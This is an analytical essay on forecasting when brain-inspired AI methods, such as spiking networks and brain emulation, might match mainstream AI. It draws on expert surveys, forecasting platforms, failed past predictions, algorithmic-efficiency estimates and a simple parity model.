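*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013. The poll's invitees were attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI and two on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose any number of 17 options.

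| Approach | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

Neuroscience ranked well in Müller and Bostrom's survey, slightly ahead of neural networks, hardware and data, the three ingredients that have driven most progress since. But only about four more people chose it than chose neural networks. Müller and Bostrom included the question mainly to get respondents thinking before they named dates, and they describe the options as an eclectic mix without much significance. Some respondents may also have answered carelessly, since almost 18% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", while only 4% said that high-level machine intelligence would never have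 an even chance of existing.

The result for emulation depends heavily on who was surveyed. At the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, 46% of respondents picked it, while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group also replied at a much higher rate than the most-cited authors, 65% compared with 29%, so it supplied about two thirds of all the votes for emulation. PT-AI, the website of the philosophy conference, lists the respondents' disciplines. Of the 170 respondents, 107 were computer scientists and three came from biology or neuroscience. About 71 people selected computational neuroscience, so nearly all of them were judging a field other than their own.

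### Language researchers in 2022

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked a more specific question with a deadline. They surveyed researchers in natural language processing from May to June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They report the answers of 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents agreed or disagreed, fully or weakly, with a series of statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

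In the survey, 61% of those who took a side agreed that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would probably take "clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results" in linguistics or cognitive science from the last 50 years. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed on average that 47% would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement, and it suggests that a researcher's impression of what the field thinks is unreliable.

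The 61% surprised Michael and colleagues. They thought even the most-cited systems of 2022 failed the test, because those systems took little from cognitive science beyond rough ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all much more than 50 years old. A strict judge would probably say the same of today's large transformers. A strict "yes" in 2030 is unlikely, because a new system would have to appear and overtake established ones in citations within four years. A lenient judge might count the reinforcement learning now used to train language models, which owes something to research on how animals learn. The statement is better than most survey questions because it has a date, but whether it is judged true will depend on who decides what "clear inspiration" means.

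It is also only loosely about the brain. A system inspired by a theory of grammar would count, but a spiking network based on recordings of single neurons might not. A third statement, that strong built-in assumptions designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems, has the same problem. 51% of respondents agreed with it, but Michael and colleagues' examples of such assumptions included universal grammar and symbolic systems as well as "cognitively-inspired computational primitives".

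### Doubts about scaling

In the most widely quoted recent figure, 76% of survey respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its panel on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. 53% of the respondents worked in North America.

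That figure may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a third had answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 120 people, probably those most interested in the subject.

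Doubts about scaling are not evidence for brain-inspired AI, although its advocates sometimes treat them that way. Some other approach could produce AGI, or none could. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI, combinations of neural networks with symbolic methods 45%, brain-inspired methods 5%, and all other outcomes, including no AGI, the remaining 30%. This respondent would be among the 76% who doubt scaling, but would also expect brain-inspired methods to fail.

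Many real respondents seem to hold views of this kind. AAAI asked its respondents for the smallest share of symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic and owe little to neuroscience, that human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at half or more. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, about a third picked methods that are not yet known. AAAI's respondents were more favorable to the brain sciences when asked about AI that acts in the physical world. Of those who answered, 80% agreed that concepts from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy help in developing it. However, only 31% of respondents chose this topic, so those who agreed number roughly 118, and they were asked only whether such concepts are helpful.

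The 76% is the share of respondents who doubted scaling, not the probability that it will fail. If every respondent gave scaling a 40% chance of success, all of them could reasonably answer "unlikely", and a journalist could report that 100% of experts doubted it. To score a group's forecast, someone has to ask each member for a probability.

Even if scaling produces AGI, spiking networks could still take over the market for low-power sensors. Forecasters should therefore ask separately about each brain-inspired method and the task on which it is supposed to beat the alternatives.

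#### How much 2026 has changed

Since these surveys, mainstream models have become far better at mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2. Respondents who thought in early 2025 that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic might well give a lower figure now. AAAI's numbers are therefore useful as a record of opinion at the time, but not as a measure of what experts believe in December 2026.

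It is harder to say whether events have proved right the 17% of language researchers who believed in scaling. Their statement was about "established existing techniques", and since 2022 engineers have not only enlarged their models but also used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering. The improvement therefore came partly from new engineering, which did not depend on any new finding about the brain. So one of the third approaches that respondents may have had in mind has already arrived, and it has strengthened mainstream AI.

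### What neuroscientists expect

Neuroscientists know more than AI researchers about what the brain can offer, but surveys of them mostly cover other topics. When The Transmitter asked neuroscientists about the future of their field, they named computational neuroscience among its fastest-growing areas, and AI and deep learning featured prominently among the most transformative tools of the past five years. Some wanted the field to prioritize intelligence and embodied cognition over the next ten years, while just as many wanted it to turn toward medical applications. These answers mainly show how much neuroscientists value AI as a tool, and they include no forecast of what neuroscience will do for AI.

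The survey behind *What are memories made of?* includes dates, but for brain emulation rather than brain-inspired AI. Between August and October 2024, its organizers wrote to researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and to people with abstracts at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. They offered $75 to the memory experts and $20 to the COSYNE group. The response rates were 12.1% and 7.3%, respectively. In total, 312 people responded, and 230 of them finished the survey.

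To count, an emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the original brain. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that one would exist for each species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

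The dates for human emulation are approximate because respondents had to pick the nearest year from a list that jumps from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. A median of 2125 could therefore stand for anything from about 2110 to 2137. Most respondents thought human emulation was eventually possible, and only 10.3% gave it less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved.

People who work on emulation expect it much sooner. Schons calls human-scale emulation in our lifetime "a monumental task" but still expects an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain by about 2034. The median neuroscientist gave only a 10% chance that even the worm, whose brain is far smaller, would be emulated by 2035. This disagreement is more useful to a forecaster than the distant dates for humans, because at least one side will look badly wrong within ten years. The Allen Institute's view is closer to Schons's. In *How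 far are we from a human brain simulation*, Muir (2026) writes that researchers could reproduce how a small animal's brain works within several years, and that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime". Forecasters can't score the second claim, because "might" is compatible with any outcome.

Predicted dates for brain emulation are also a poor guide to when brain-inspired AI will improve. Engineers got the idea for convolution from recordings of a few dozen cells, long before anyone could emulate a visual cortex. Even a perfect emulation might run too slowly to help them.

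### Knowledge and interest

None of these groups is ideally placed to judge. Machine-learning researchers see what larger models can do every day, but most have little training in neuroscience. Neuroscientists often know a lot about one circuit but less about how engineers train a large network. Both also have a stake in the answer. A university researcher who can't afford a large computing cluster has a reason to hope that progress depends on more than scale, and academics made up 73% of the language researchers and 67% of AAAI's respondents.

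Answers to Michael and colleagues' survey differed by sector and location. In academia, 82% of respondents agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field, compared with 58% in industry. In the United States, 61% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some meaningful sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, so a different mix of countries could have changed the overall results by several percentage points. Nobody knows how the 95% of researchers who did not take part would have answered.

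The neuroscientists' estimates of how likely it was that memories could be recovered from a preserved brain did not differ significantly with their self-rated knowledge of memory, brain preservation or neural modelling. Their estimates correlated strongly (0.76) with what they thought others would say, even though opinions varied widely. Like the language researchers, they seem to have misjudged how many colleagues disagreed with them.

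The most informative respondents would be people who have built both brain-inspired and mainstream systems, but there are few of them, and many have a career stake in one side. Someone running a new survey could at least report each group's answers separately and ask every respondent for the probability of the same precisely defined event.

### The 2026 roadmap as a forecast

A roadmap is also a form of expert judgement, though its writers choose their own questions. The 2026 NeuroAI roadmap by Zador and colleagues came out of an August 2025 workshop of about seventy researchers and program managers. It sets goals for three periods: up to five years, five to ten years, and ten to twenty years. Most of the writers work on neuroscience, robotics or neuromorphic engineering at universities, and they ask for training programs, chip fabrication and other support for the field. They know the work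 well, but they also have a reason to present it optimistically.

The dates below count from 2026, and the last column considers whether someone could score each goal as written.

| Goal | Due | Could it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained neuromorphic twin of the mouse brain | 2031 | Only once "coarse-grained" has a definition |
| Community benchmarks for continual learning | 2031 | Yes, but publishing a test is easy |
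| Digital twin based on a primate's connectome | 2036 | Partly, since the connectome will either exist or not |
| Functional digital twin of the human brain and peripheral nerves | 2046 | No, "functional" is too vague |
| Agents that accumulate knowledge for years without getting worse | 2046 | Yes, with a fixed test and period |
| AI supercomputer that draws less than a kilowatt | 2046 | Yes, with a fixed workload |

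The mouse goal could be nearly certain to succeed by 2031 or nearly certain to fail, depending on how the twin is defined. If the twin only needs 70 million simple spiking neurons on neuromorphic chips, the hardware has existed for years, because Intel's Hala Point holds more than a billion. If it has to follow the mouse's actual wiring, it needs a connectome, and the US National Institutes of Health doesn't plan to have the infrastructure for one until 2033. Zador and colleagues write only that the twin "is feasible" within five years, and don't predict that anyone will build it.

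The supercomputer is the best candidate for a forecasting target. It is supposed to match today's large clusters while using less power than a household appliance. If a frontier model's 50-gigawatt-hour training run takes 100 days, the cluster draws an average of

50,000,000 kWh / 2,400 h ≈ 21,000 kW

so reaching one kilowatt requires a 21,000-fold improvement. That is 14.3 doublings in 20 years, or one every 1.4 years. A forecaster can compare this with measured progress in energy per operation every year, without waiting until 2046. The goal would still need a rule on whether a mainstream chip may win, since Zador and colleagues expect the result to require brain-like features such as sparse computation and event-driven processing, and ordinary chips keep improving too.

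They also think scaling alone is unlikely to close the gap between AI and animals in physical skill, a prediction that would be easy to test. In April 2026 they wrote that no existing system could make an omelet in an unfamiliar kitchen, starting with cracking an egg and separating the yolk. If a robot trained with ordinary deep learning could do this reliably, that would be evidence against their argument. Success by a robot whose controller depended on a specific finding about animals would support it, provided that an ablation showed the borrowed part was needed.

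Zador and colleagues warn that in fast-moving fields, five-year projections tend to be optimistic and ten- to twenty-year projections tend to be conservative. They cite the Human Genome Project and the US BRAIN Initiative, which they say both exceeded their long-term goals. Two examples chosen after they had succeeded are weak evidence, and the best-known ten-year forecast in brain simulation was far too optimistic.

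### Forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms avoid some of the problems of surveys because they publish rules for deciding the outcome and collect probabilities. But their open questions are about brain emulation, and none seems to cover spiking networks, local learning rules or whether brain-inspired AI will match mainstream AI.

The longest-running forecasting question is *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, on the site Metaculus. It resolves as "yes" if someone creates a working, lasting and sane emulation of a human, based on direct simulation of the connectome, before any other kind of human-level digital intelligence exists. If neither exists by 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous and nobody gets a score. The latest available forecast, from December 2024, was 1.5%, with a range of 1% to 3%, from 429 forecasters.

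A second Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, also stood at 1.5% that month. Only 49 forecasters answered it, and their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 30%. *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*, a thinly traded market on the play-money site Manifold, stood at 80% in August 2025.

The market's 80% is compatible with the 1.5% for emulation coming first, because emulation could be very likely by 2100 and still almost certain to arrive after mainstream AI. The 80% does conflict with the neuroscientists, whose median respondent gave an even chance only by 2125. Their answer deserves more weight, because the market has little activity and its resolution rule has little to do with whether the emulation works. It resolves as "yes" only if more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that the emulated person's identity has survived.

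Very low probabilities on such distant questions also get little correction, because forecasters gain almost nothing by refining them and may wait decades for the result. Under the squared-error rule, if the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1.5% gets a penalty of 0.0002 and one of 3% gets 0.0009. The safest reading is that forecasters consider emulation very unlikely to be the first route to human-level AI. The platforms have no forecasts for brain-inspired methods in general.

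### Forecasts that have come due

On July 22, 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that his group's mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain (*A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram, 2009). "We can do it within 10 years", he said, and promised that if they succeeded they would send a hologram to talk to the audience. In 2013 the European Commission awarded a billion euros to the Human Brain Project, which he had founded.

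Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises*, a republished article from The Atlantic, checked the forecast on its tenth anniversary and concluded, "He did not succeed." Markram was still far from his goal. When Mackenzie looked back on 15 years of Markram's Blue Brain Project in *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, the project still aimed to simulate the mouse brain and "eventually" the human one. In Markram's defense, he said "we can", which is weaker than "we will", and he included an "if". But a forecast worded that way can attract money with no penalty to its author if it fails. If Markram had given it a probability of 90%, the penalty would have been 0.81 out of a possible 1.

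Dharmendra Modha of IBM made a more modest prediction, that by 2019 the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reported it in 2010, with the warning that such a simulation would at best resemble "a baby brain, or perhaps a psychotic one". Modha's date passed too. Other forecasts have done better:

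| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram: detailed model of the human brain | 2009 | 2019 | Missed |
| Modha: basic elements of a human brain in real time | by 2010 | 2019 | Missed; the neuron count came in 2024, at 1/120 of real speed |
| Stevenson and Kording: about 1,000 neurons recorded at once | 2011 | 2026 | Largely met |
| K computer simulation: whole human brain on a supercomputer of the 2020s | 2019 | 2029 | Met in 2024, in neuron count only |

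Four forecasts are too few to establish a success rate, and people remember spectacular failures better than ordinary ones. Still, the two that came true, at least in part, extrapolated a quantity that researchers had measured for years. Markram predicted a working brain, which also required knowledge that nobody had, such as how synapses change over time.

Groups have sometimes forecast better than their most confident members. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, the organizers asked attendees when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 110 votes, which Müller and Bostrom published, 12 were for within ten years, which turned out to be wrong, and 59 were for more than fifty years or never. Most of the voters would presumably have disagreed with Markram's prediction in 2009.

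The roadmap's mouse twin combines both types of forecast. A simulation with 70 million neurons by 2031 is a forecast about capacity, and it will probably come true if someone funds the work. Zador and colleagues also want the twin to test how the brain's wiring supports learning and behavior, but the record gives much less reason for confidence in that goal.

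## Combining the indicators into a forecast

Forecasting specialists tend to recommend combining measured trends with human judgement. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, collected these specialists' views with the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, organizers summarize the answers, and the experts respond again after reading the summary. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to the most famous expert.

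Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to help identify which topics and methods AI forecasting researchers should prioritize. Fifteen answered four open questions, and 12 of them then rated the resulting list of methods from 1 to 5.

| Method | Importance | Feasibility | Ratings of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (statistics plus judgement) | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
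| Bibliometrics and similar data mining | 3.67 | 4.00 | 6 |
| Expert elicitation | 3.38 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |

With so few ratings, each average for importance is uncertain by about 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the lead of hybrid methods over extrapolation could easily be due to chance. The panel rated each method's importance for future research, not its past accuracy. Participants exchanged few views, leaving only two minor comments on the summary, and nobody revised a rating after seeing the others'. The low score for prediction markets is still interesting, because a third of the 15 respondents had helped to develop forecasting platforms.

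The panel's list omits controlled comparisons, though these have corrected several claims about brain-inspired methods. It does support extrapolation, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a good example. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. This worked because a chess rating measures exactly what they wanted to forecast, whereas few indicators of brain-inspired AI measure their target as directly.

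### A target that can be scored

An example target is a paper, published by December 31, 2036, that describes a language model whose units send one another only spikes. The model must score at least 70% on MMLU, must have learned without copying the weights or outputs of a mainstream model, and must have taken no more electricity to train than the most efficient mainstream model with that score.

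The ban on copying excludes converted models such as SpikingBrain2.0, which already comes close to 70%. Electricity use has to be measured with a meter, because estimates of the energy that spikes save have ranged from a factor of 1.9 to a factor of 43. If companies don't publish their electricity use, the comparison is with the best published figure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention "resolution councils", groups that decide hard cases, and it would be wise to name the members before anyone knows the outcome.

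### Time to parity

A simple model gives a first estimate of the date. Let G be the number of times more energy the brain-inspired method needs today. Each year its cost falls by a factor b, and the mainstream's cost falls by a factor m. After t years the gap is

G × (m / b)^t

Parity means that the gap equals 1, so (b / m)^T = G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of years to parity:

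T = ln G / (ln b − ln m)

With G = 100, b = 10 and m = 6, the time to parity is 4.61 / 0.51, or about nine years. If b is equal to or less than m, parity never comes. The value of m comes from a measurement, but the gap of 100 and the yearly gain of 10 are assumptions.

The value of m comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they combined 38 of them into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

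score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. From 1,324 scores they estimated C for 179 models, then related it to the computation F used in training:

C = k ln F + q

Here q is the quality of the algorithms and data. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, q stays the same, so we can estimate k from the differences between them. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

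This figure is very uncertain, mainly because k differed between families. Across the three families, the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was 9 when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

Other estimates differ just as much. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and estimates 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate of about 20, with an 80% range of 2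 to 200. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms.

The choice among these estimates decides the forecast:

| Estimate of m | m | Years to parity if G = 100 and b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 | 2.6 |
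| Ho and colleagues, using Llama 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 | 44 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | Never |
| MIRI | 20 | Never |

The starting gap, G, matters much less than m. A tenfold error in G moves the parity date by 4.5 years, while raising m from 6 to 9 moves it by 35. If G is 10 instead of 100, parity comes in 4.5 years, and if G is 1,000, it comes in 13.5.

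#### Computation, data and scale

The target is for electricity use, but Ho and colleagues measured computation. Chips also become more efficient, so if b includes better chips, m must include them too. Hernandez and Brown estimate that hardware improves 11-fold over seven years under Moore's law, or by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Multiplying 6 by 1.4 gives an m of about 8.5, which lengthens the wait from nine years to 27.

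Spiking networks can learn from the same training data as mainstream models, which favors brain-inspired methods. Epoch AI argues that much of the mainstream's improvement probably comes from better data instead of better algorithms. If better data multiplies b and m by the same amount, it cancels out of the formula and doesn't affect the date. Suppose half of the mainstream's progress, on a logarithmic scale, comes from data, which is a factor of about 2.4 a year. To reach a b of 10, designers of spiking networks would then have to supply a factor of only 4.1 a year themselves.

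The formula also assumes that the gap is the same for small and large networks, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In its ablation tests on small networks, the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that grow with scale. According to Epoch AI, the paper found that a transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older recurrent design, at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16.

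If spiking networks also scale worse than transformers, the gap will widen as engineers train larger models, even if neither method improves. If they scale better, a small test will understate how well they would do at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results over five orders of magnitude, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain. A forecaster should therefore measure G at three or four network sizes and see whether it rises with size.

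### What went wrong with biological anchors

A well-known forecast has already failed because of the value it assumed for algorithmic efficiency. In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report on "biological anchors", which used the brain as a yardstick for AI and not as a source of methods. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. These included the computation a human brain performs and all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution, about 10^45 operations. Cotra then estimated when developers would have that much "effective" computation, meaning the number of operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The forecast centered on the 2050s.

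Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, finds that most of the model held up. Spending on chips and the price of computation were roughly as expected. Even the strange anchors had little effect on the result, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. But Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, and the actual figure was closer to 200%, or a factor of 3. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. At the faster rate, it would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in 12 years instead of 22. When John Crox put the corrected figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the date for AGI came out as 2030.

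The wrong value came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of ImageNet. Cotra reduced their rate further because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but cannot yet do so for AGI. The argument was reasonable, but progress was faster on harder tasks than on matching AlexNet, an easy task on which engineers had already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress received less attention than any other part of the model.

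Underestimating mainstream progress delays a forecast of AGI, but it also makes brain-inspired AI look closer to parity than it is. Suppose the gap is 100-fold and brain-inspired AI improves 2.5-fold a year. If mainstream AI improves 1.3-fold a year (m = 1.3), parity is seven years away. If m is 3, the gap widens and parity never comes.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized the biological-anchors model for treating quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges. The parity formula has the same weakness, but it is easy to fix. Closing a gap of 100 in ten years requires b / m to average at least 100^(1/10), or about 1.58, so a forecaster can estimate the probability that the average will be that high.

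Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about ln m follows a bell curve centered on ln 6 with a standard deviation of 1, which roughly matches the range from Ho and colleagues. Suppose also that the uncertainty about ln b is independent and half as large. The probability of parity by the end of 2036 is then:

| Best guess for b | Probability of parity within ten years |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 3 | 15% |
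| 1.5 | 5% |

The value of 10 now looks optimistic. The result for Xue and colleagues' corrected network, the nearest thing to a measurement, implies that the number of parameters needed for a fixed ImageNet accuracy has shrunk by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Parameter count isn't the same as energy use, and better data would add to the gain, so 3 is a fair guess. Using 3 gives 15%, although much of that 15% comes from the chance that Ho and colleagues overestimated mainstream progress.

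### From a base rate to a probability

The parity model uses only a few numbers, so it helps to make a second estimate from the history of such methods. Because nobody has counted the failed attempts, the base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 3%, which is a little high for a ten-year target, since convolution took five decades.

The forecaster then adjusts the base rate with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the target will be met, divided by the probability of seeing it if the target won't be met. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, and a ratio of 1 leaves it alone. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

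new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The ratios below are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Kind of evidence | Finding | Assumed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Paper counts | Papers on spiking networks have multiplied since 2016, but so have AI papers in general | 1 |
| Benchmark scores | Zhou and colleagues' directly trained spiking model scored below BERT, from 2018 | 0.5 |
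| Controlled comparisons | Shen and colleagues found much smaller differences between spiking networks after equal training | 0.8 |
| Chips | Pan and colleagues' simulated spiking circuit drew about half the power of an 8-bit one | 1.2 |
| Brain data | Mineault and colleagues found no clear advantage over adversarial training | 1 |
| Expert judgement | Most of AAAI's respondents doubted scaling, but this doesn't favor spikes in particular | 1 |

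The ratio for chips is modest because the circuit runs a trained model, while the target is about the energy used in training. A probability of 3% means odds of 0.031. Multiplying those odds by 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 gives odds of about 0.015, or a probability of about 1.5%.

#### Counting a signal only once

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something that the others don't already contain. For example, a spiking network might set a spectacular record next year. The record would raise the benchmark trend, a hundred follow-up papers would raise the publication count, and researchers who had read about it would give more optimistic answers in a survey. If the forecaster assigned each of the three a ratio of 2, the odds would rise eightfold and the probability would go from 3% to 20%. But all three reflect the same event, which would raise the probability to only about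 6% if counted once.

For each indicator, a forecaster can ask whether it would still have changed if the others had stayed the same. For example, survey answers are new evidence if they were collected before the record, but mostly not if the respondents cite it. When two indicators partly overlap, the forecaster can roughly correct for this by shrinking the second indicator's likelihood ratio toward 1, for example by taking its square root.

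The parity model and the base-rate estimate also overlap, because both depend on the performance gap between spiking and mainstream networks. Multiplying in the model's 15% as independent evidence would therefore be wrong, and averaging the two estimates is safer. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.015 for the base-rate estimate and 0.18 for the model, is about 0.05, or a probability of about 5%. This is a hybrid forecast in the Delphi study's sense, because it combines a fitted trend with judgement.

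### A breakthrough without warning

The calculation so far assumes that the indicators will show progress before parity arrives. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, disputes this in *Foom and Doom 1*. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm across its whole surface, since the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome. People invented science and rockets with the same brain design that evolved among hunter-gatherers. He concludes that a learning algorithm far more powerful than today's exists and that researchers haven't found it yet.

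According to Byrnes, this algorithm will look like an unimpressive toy until it is nearly complete, because language models already do so much that nobody will pay attention to a rival until it does something they can't. By then it will have almost all the necessary parts. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field, would take at most 30 person-years of further research. Training might need only about the computing power of a gaming computer. If this is right, brain-inspired methods could show flat benchmark scores until a year or two before they overtake everything else.

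In the most detailed reply, a commenter on the essay argues that weaker versions would come first. Engineers would combine a half-understood brain algorithm with a language model as soon as this helped, so existing trends would start to shift before they stopped holding. The first versions would also be inefficient and need large clusters. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody with far more computing power would have built a system that automated large parts of AI research. The commenter adds that chess and Go programs took years to go from matching ordinary players to matching the best.

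Byrnes answers that a brain-like algorithm might gain nothing from being combined with a language model. Language models learn largely by imitation, whereas a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means instead of repeating it. Training a brain-like system to imitate might even interfere with its learning. In that case, the early versions would be no better than existing models and would not change any trend.

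Another commenter argues that because evolution works in small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, so engineers should also benefit from having only some of the parts. A third objects that this depends on the order in which engineers copy the parts. Inventors developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

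Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but points out that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, came many years after they first became possible. A few such cases justify giving a sudden breakthrough a small probability, even if no trend points to one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, criticized biological anchors on related grounds. He expected a new paradigm that nobody could express as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten finds no such shift by 2026. Reasoning models caused a visible acceleration from 2024, but they were built on existing language models, as the gradual view would predict.

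#### What flat indicators can and can't rule out

If the indicators stay flat, a forecaster should lower the probability of gradual parity but leave the probability of a sudden breakthrough almost unchanged. Suppose the forecaster starts with 10% for gradual success, 3% for sudden success and 87% for neither. Suppose also that the chance of seeing several flat years is 20% if success will be gradual and 90% in the other two cases. After those years, the probability of gradual success falls to 0.02 / 0.83, or 2.4%, and the probability of sudden success rises slightly to 0.027 / 0.83, or 3.3%.

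Flat data cannot refute Byrnes's argument, however much of it accumulates, which is both a weakness in the argument and a warning to forecasters. Better evidence would come from a yearly ablation in which researchers add the most promising brain-inspired part to a strong language model while keeping total computation equal. If gradual integration is possible, the gain from adding that part should start to grow before anything dramatic happens.

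The example target requires spikes, so it wouldn't count a sudden breakthrough that copied the cortex's learning algorithm without them. The forecast therefore also needs a second target, which could drop that requirement and accept any method whose gain disappears when researchers remove a specific feature taken from the brain. The second target should have a probability higher than 5%, since it covers many more methods.

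### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do part of AI research, which could change both b and m. If they let both approaches make two years of progress in one year, both logarithms in the formula double, and the wait falls from nine years to 4.5. But if b is below m, the gap grows twice as fast.

A small advantage for one side can determine whether brain-inspired AI reaches parity, and when. If AI speeds up mainstream research alone by 30%, m rises from 6 to 6^1.3, or about 10.3. That is above b's value of 10, so brain-inspired AI never reaches parity. If AI speeds up brain-inspired research alone by 30%, b rises from 10 to about 20, and brain-inspired AI reaches parity in under four years.

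Mainstream AI seems more likely to have the advantage. Its companies own the strongest models and most of the computing power for experiments, and their automated researchers will mostly work on the systems the companies sell. AI could still help brain-inspired research by searching a neuroscience literature too large for any person to read, and by writing the specialized code that unusual designs need to run fast on ordinary chips. Animal experiments and chip manufacturing are harder to speed up, so methods that need new brain data or new hardware will probably benefit least.

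AI progress could also run away, with better AI doing better research and so improving itself ever faster. Epoch AI describes the usual model, in which doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress runs away if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many are based on efficiency improving by a factor of 3 a year, and a higher figure such as 10 would raise r and make a runaway more likely.

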